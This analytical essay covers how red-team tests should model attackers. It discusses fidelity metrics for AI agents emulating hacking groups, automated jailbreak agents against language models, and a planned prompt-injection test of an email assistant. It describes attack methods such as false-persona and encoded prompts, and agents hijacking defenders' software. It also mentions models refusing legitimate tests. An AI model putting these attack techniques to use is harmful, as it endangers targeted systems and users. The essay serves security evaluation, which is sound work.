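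Firms have less freedom to invent scenarios than the word "fictive" suggests. The intelligence report must contain at least three complete scenarios for the attackers with the highest threat scores, so a firm can't invent a threat because it has run out of known ones. The test plan must also give the attacker, motives and goals for every scenario, including the fictive one, a requirement many jailbreak papers would not meet.

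But the regulation doesn't specify what evidence would show that an imagined threat has predictive value, so people have to judge that themselves. The intelligence provider recommends scenarios, the testers judge whether they are feasible, the test managers comment, and the authority has to approve the intelligence report. This can work if one of them asks what supports each assumption. Otherwise, an ungrounded scenario could meet every written requirement.

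The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework for intelligence-led red-teaming that the European Central Bank published in 2018. According to the opening recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, the regulation mirrors TIBER-EU's methodology, process and structure. The recitals also attribute particular rules, including the twelve-week minimum, to experience with TIBER-EU. The exception for a fictive threat probably comes from TIBER-EU too, but the recitals don't confirm this or explain why the regulation allows such a threat and limits it to one.

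A limit of one speculative scenario per test is crude but useful. It stops a consultant from selling a bank three exotic attacks while criminals keep using stolen passwords, and it ensures that the test also includes at least two intelligence-led scenarios. Its main weakness is that it doesn't limit effort. The plan must include a schedule for each scenario, but no rule prevents the speculative one from taking up most of the twelve weeks.

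### Measuring how closely a test follows its attacker

Researchers have started to measure fidelity by comparing the techniques used in an exercise with those on record for the attacker. They use two fractions:

precision = techniques both used and documented / all techniques used

recall = techniques both used and documented / all techniques documented

A tester who copies one habit of a group and then stops has perfect precision and almost no recall.

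In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the profiles of five state-backed hacking groups. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, attacked a simulated company network and a simulated military network, both protected by AI defenders. They broke into the company network in all ten experiments. The military network had stronger internal barriers, and all ten experiments there ended in a successful defense or a stalemate. The table shows precision on the company network.

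| Assigned group | Techniques used | Of these, documented for the group | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The agents behaved much more like one another than the groups do, even though these figures look respectable. Under all five profiles, the agents began with network scans and password guessing. In eight of the ten break-ins, they took over the defenders' own management software, a tactic that was in none of their profiles. No agent used custom malware, encrypted its communications or tried to destroy evidence, although several of these groups are known for hiding their tracks.

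Recall was much lower. Across all 20 experiments, the agents used between 4 and 34 per cent of the documented techniques that the networks could support. Some shortfall is expected, because a group's profile combines many campaigns and no single intrusion would use every technique in it. It would be fairer to measure recall against the techniques a team planned to use.

Precision also needs a baseline. Many groups scan networks and steal passwords, so an agent with no assigned profile would also partly match each one. Without knowing how much it would match, it is hard to tell whether 55 per cent reflects imitation of Lazarus or just ordinary hacking. Balassone and colleagues claim that such agents could plausibly pass for the real groups, but also write that the agents' traces bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles. The evidence better supports the second claim. They were also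 testing their own software with a single attacking model, and a language model first matched actions to techniques before a person reviewed the matches.

Automated planning has similar gaps. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had language models turn 11 threat reports into attack plans and then run them. The plans from the best of four models had 74 per cent precision and 52 per cent recall against the reports, so they left out nearly half of what the reports described. Yet 84 per cent of the steps ran successfully, so a high success rate does not show that a test resembles the attack it copies.

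Their program also rewrites failed commands and retries them up to three times. On ten reports from another dataset, this raised the share of successful steps from 33 to 65 per cent, so about half of the steps that eventually worked had failed in their original form. A rewritten command may do something the attacker never did, and a careful team would log each one as a departure. The program's main attraction is its low cost, about $0.35 in model fees per plan. Each plan took a little over three minutes, whereas MITRE's evaluation programme has published 14 hand-built scenarios in six years.

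Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025), in *Bounty Hunter*, approach fidelity from the other end and ask what emulation software must be able to do. From earlier work they derive four requirements:

- It pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions.
- It covers a wide range of TTPs.
- Its users can adjust the attacker's characteristics, such as skill or stealth, or restrict it to one group's techniques.
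- It can vary its route between runs, and also repeat a run exactly.

Only the adjustable characteristics directly concern resemblance to a particular attacker. Wide coverage can even reduce that resemblance, because many attackers use only a few methods and a faithful imitation would be just as limited.

Their program shows how a constraint can become a number. It gives each possible action a value *f* according to how much it helps towards the goal, and then adjusts the value for how easily defenders would notice:

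adjusted value = f × d^w

Here *d* is the action's detectability and *w* is a setting that the user chooses. In one experiment, the program could gather the same information with a well-known hacking script (*d* = 2) or with tools already on the computer (*d* = 1.27). Both actions started with a value of 401. With *w* = 1, the script scored 802 and the existing tools scored 509, so the program chose the script. With *w* = −1, the scores were about 201 and 316, so it chose the existing tools. Specifying in the threat model that the attacker fears detection can therefore change what the test does, but someone still has to estimate how strong that fear is.

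The main demonstration also departed from the documented APT29 campaign whose steps it used. It replaced the original phishing email with password guessing and ran on a network with Microsoft's antivirus software turned off. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues disclose both changes. The demonstration can still show that the software can plan an attack, but the changes would make it a poor estimate of how a defended company would fare against APT29.

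Precision and recall also ignore the attacker's knowledge, access, budget and number of attempts, which need checking separately.

### What attacker succeeds 85 per cent of the time?

Some automated red-teaming doesn't try to imitate anybody. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present an AI agent built by their security firm, Dreadnode. An operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks and scores the answers. Its success rate against Llama Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025, was about 85 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours, pursuing 68 harmful goals.

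The 85 per cent is an average over the methods in the test:

overall success rate = sum of (share of attempts using a method × success rate of that method)

The 85 per cent success rate reflects the mix of attacks Dreadnode chose to run. Nobody attacks with exactly that mix, so the figure doesn't estimate any particular attacker's chance of success. According to Help Net Security, two of the three attack types succeeded every time, as did prompts that gave the model a false persona, while prompts disguised in a simple encoding succeeded 75 per cent of the time. A criminal who relies on false personas would therefore succeed almost every time, and one who prefers encodings would succeed less often.

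It most closely fits an attacker who has a large library of attacks, a second AI model to write and judge his attempts, and no fear of losing his account. Few such attackers would need the library or the second model, since they could fine-tune an open-weight model like Llama Scout to stop refusing. If an attacker used the model through a company's website instead, the company might ban him long before the 674th attack.

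The same model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted as both attacker and judge. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that more cautious models sometimes refused to help with legitimate tests. So the choice of attacker depended partly on which model would run the tests. The run produced 232 findings marked critical, and someone would have to check how many were the judge's errors.

The tool can still show quickly that a weakness exists, and a developer could run the same attacks after every update to see whether the model had become worse. Nobody has formally compared it with human experts, and Dheekonda thinks skilled people are still better at long deceptions and at combining flaws in new ways. He also said he hadn't coordinated with Meta before publishing the model's harmful answers, so the run fell short on disclosure as well as on threat modelling.

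Other automated systems show how strongly the rules of a test affect its result. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacking program succeeded against a customer-management system about 37 per cent of the time on its first attempt, more than 85 per cent within three attempts, and nearly always within ten. If each attempt had an independent 37 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 75 per cent of the time, so the program seems to have improved over successive attempts.

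A test can also be unrealistic because it gives the attacker too much feedback. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests AI agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack, the attacker reads the judge's comments on its earlier attempts and adapts. The rival bidder would see only what the assistant sent back. *AgentRedBench* also started with 1,731 scenarios, kept only those that had at least partly worked on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and chose the final 215 from these. It therefore treats its absolute success rates as upper bounds and relies on the comparison between models.

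### An engagement for the email assistant

The construction company can afford one engagement this year, and it chooses two scenarios for it. In the intelligence-led scenario, a thief wants the API key that the assistant uses to reach its language model. The speculative scenario is about the rival bidder, and its assumptions rest on the same evidence as his original threat model. The company and its figures are still invented, but some of the evidence comes from real attacks.

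| Assumption | Key thief, with evidence | Rival bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To copy the key and sell access to the model. Mandiant has handled several such thefts. | To learn a bid price before the deadline. |
| Knowledge | Whatever an internet scan reveals. Strangers attacked Wiz's decoys on no better information. | The vendor's name, but not the assistant's instructions or filters. |
| Access | The server that passes requests to the model. The company's own scan found it open to the internet. | Email to any employee, and the replies. |
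| Resources | Published exploits and an AI agent. Google has described attackers who use both. | One employee for ten working days, and a subscription for rehearsal. |
| Attempts | Any number within two days. Google reported a mass theft of credentials that took under six hours. | Twenty emails. |
| Constraints | He moves on if the server resists. The company infers this from how many other servers he could try. | No email may look odd to a human reader. |
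| Weakest point | Nobody knows that he would give up after two days. | Nobody knows whether any rival would try at all. |

Before testing, the company looks for easier routes. The thief's obvious route is the server, so his scenario starts there and the testers don't need clever prompts. The rival could phone an estimator and pretend to be a colleague, steal a password with a fake login page, or ask a subcontractor who has seen the figures. He might also exploit ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an outdated component in a video-processing AI product exposed internal systems, with no prompt involved.

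A cheaper route doesn't make the assistant safe, but it reduces the value of fixing it. If the rival would simply switch to the next best method, then

yearly saving from the fix = chance that he tries × (success through the assistant − success by the next best route) × loss

Suppose that the chance of an attempt in a given year is 10 per cent, the loss from a successful attack is $5 million, and the assistant gives the attacker a 30 per cent chance of success. If the attacker has no alternative, fixing the assistant saves $150,000 a year. If a fake login page would work 25 per cent of the time, the fix saves only $25,000. The company therefore has its testers try the login page on a few consenting departments. The rules of engagement forbid bribery, so the company can only estimate how often that would work.

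For the rival's scenario, four testers attack a copy of the assistant that has the live one's settings but made-up prices in its files. They work alone, and each has ten days and a rehearsal subscription. They may select the emails that worked best in rehearsal, because the rival could do that too, but they may not see the company's logs or filter settings. Each then sends up to twenty emails to the copy and reads the replies. Afterwards, a program sends the same emails to four fresh copies to show how much of the result was luck.

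The thief's scenario runs on the live server, with a dummy key beside the real one and a spending limit on both. Testers succeed if they use the dummy key from outside the company. If they haven't got in after two days, the company gives them a login and reports the remaining stages separately.

The company also decides in advance what would invalidate a finding, since everyone will have a favourite interpretation once they see the results. For the rival's scenario, it writes down these rules.

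| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The host tells a tester a file name or a filter setting | A later success counts against an insider, but not against the rival |
| The price gets out in reply to the twenty-first email | The campaign counts as a failure, and the report mentions the extra email |
| A colleague who doesn't know about the test finds an email suspicious | Anything obtained through that email doesn't count |
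| The assistant sends out a price that matches none in the files | No success, because the assistant made it up |
| The copy's settings turn out to differ from the live ones | Successes and failures are both void until the testers repeat the run |
| Security staff knew when the emails would arrive | Failures are void, but successes stand |

### What the result could settle

The company wants to know which attacker deserves more of its security budget. It puts the chance of a successful key theft at 0.3 a year and the loss at $1 million, including stolen usage and the clean-up. The expected yearly loss is

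0.3 × $1 million = $300,000

It knows far less about the rival. A stolen price would cost $5 million in lost profit, but the chance of a successful theft in a given year could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. The expected loss is therefore between

0.01 × $5 million = $50,000 and 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million

The thief's $300,000 lies inside that range, so either the thief or the rival could rank first. Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the ranking, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.2 is 0.105, which gives $525,000 and puts the rival first. The geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by a large factor, is about 0.045, which gives roughly $224,000 and puts the thief first.

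It helps to split the rival's probability into two parts:

chance of a theft = *a* × *s*

where *a* is the chance that some rival tries during the year and *s* is the chance that he succeeds if he does. The company bids for several contracts against several competitors, and puts *a* between 0.05 and 0.25. It puts *s* between 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two low values gives 0.01, and multiplying the two high ones gives 0.2.

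The rival is the costlier threat only if *a* × *s* is greater than 0.06, since 0.06 × $5 million is $300,000. Even if *a* is as high as 0.25, *s* has to exceed 0.24, so a test that showed a lower *s* would establish that the thief is the costlier threat. No test result could establish that the rival is, because *a* might be only 0.05, and then the rival's expected loss would stay below $300,000 even if every attempt succeeded.

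The four testers and the replays give 20 runs, but even if all of them fail, the company may not be able to conclude that *s* is below 0.24. If the runs were independent, 20 failures would let it be 95 per cent confident that *s* was below 0.14. But if success depends entirely on how well a tester prepares, there are only four independent observations, and the same result is compatible with an *s* of up to 0.53. The company would need eleven testers who all failed to bring that limit below 0.24. It might reasonably prefer to spend the money on more testers and fewer replays.

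Suppose some runs succeed and the evidence suggests that *s* is between 0.3 and 0.5. The rival's expected loss is then between $75,000 and $625,000. This range is much narrower than before but still includes $300,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about *a*, and no red team can reduce that by attacking the assistant, because the testers are assigned to try every time.

Hidden instructions remain in stored mail, so the company can learn something about *a* by searching its last two years of correspondence with competitors and unknown senders. If the search finds an attempt to get a bid price, the scenario is no longer speculative, and *a* should rise sharply. If it finds nothing, *a* should fall, though not to zero, since a rival might have used wording that the search missed or might not yet have thought of the attack.

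The company's figure for the thief is also an estimate, and a range of 0.2 to 0.4 would widen the overlap. But the company may not need a ranking to act. Suppose stopping the assistant from replying to outsiders would cost $20,000 a year in staff time. Even at the bottom of the original range, the expected loss from the rival is $50,000, so the change pays for itself unless the rival could cause nearly as much damage another way.
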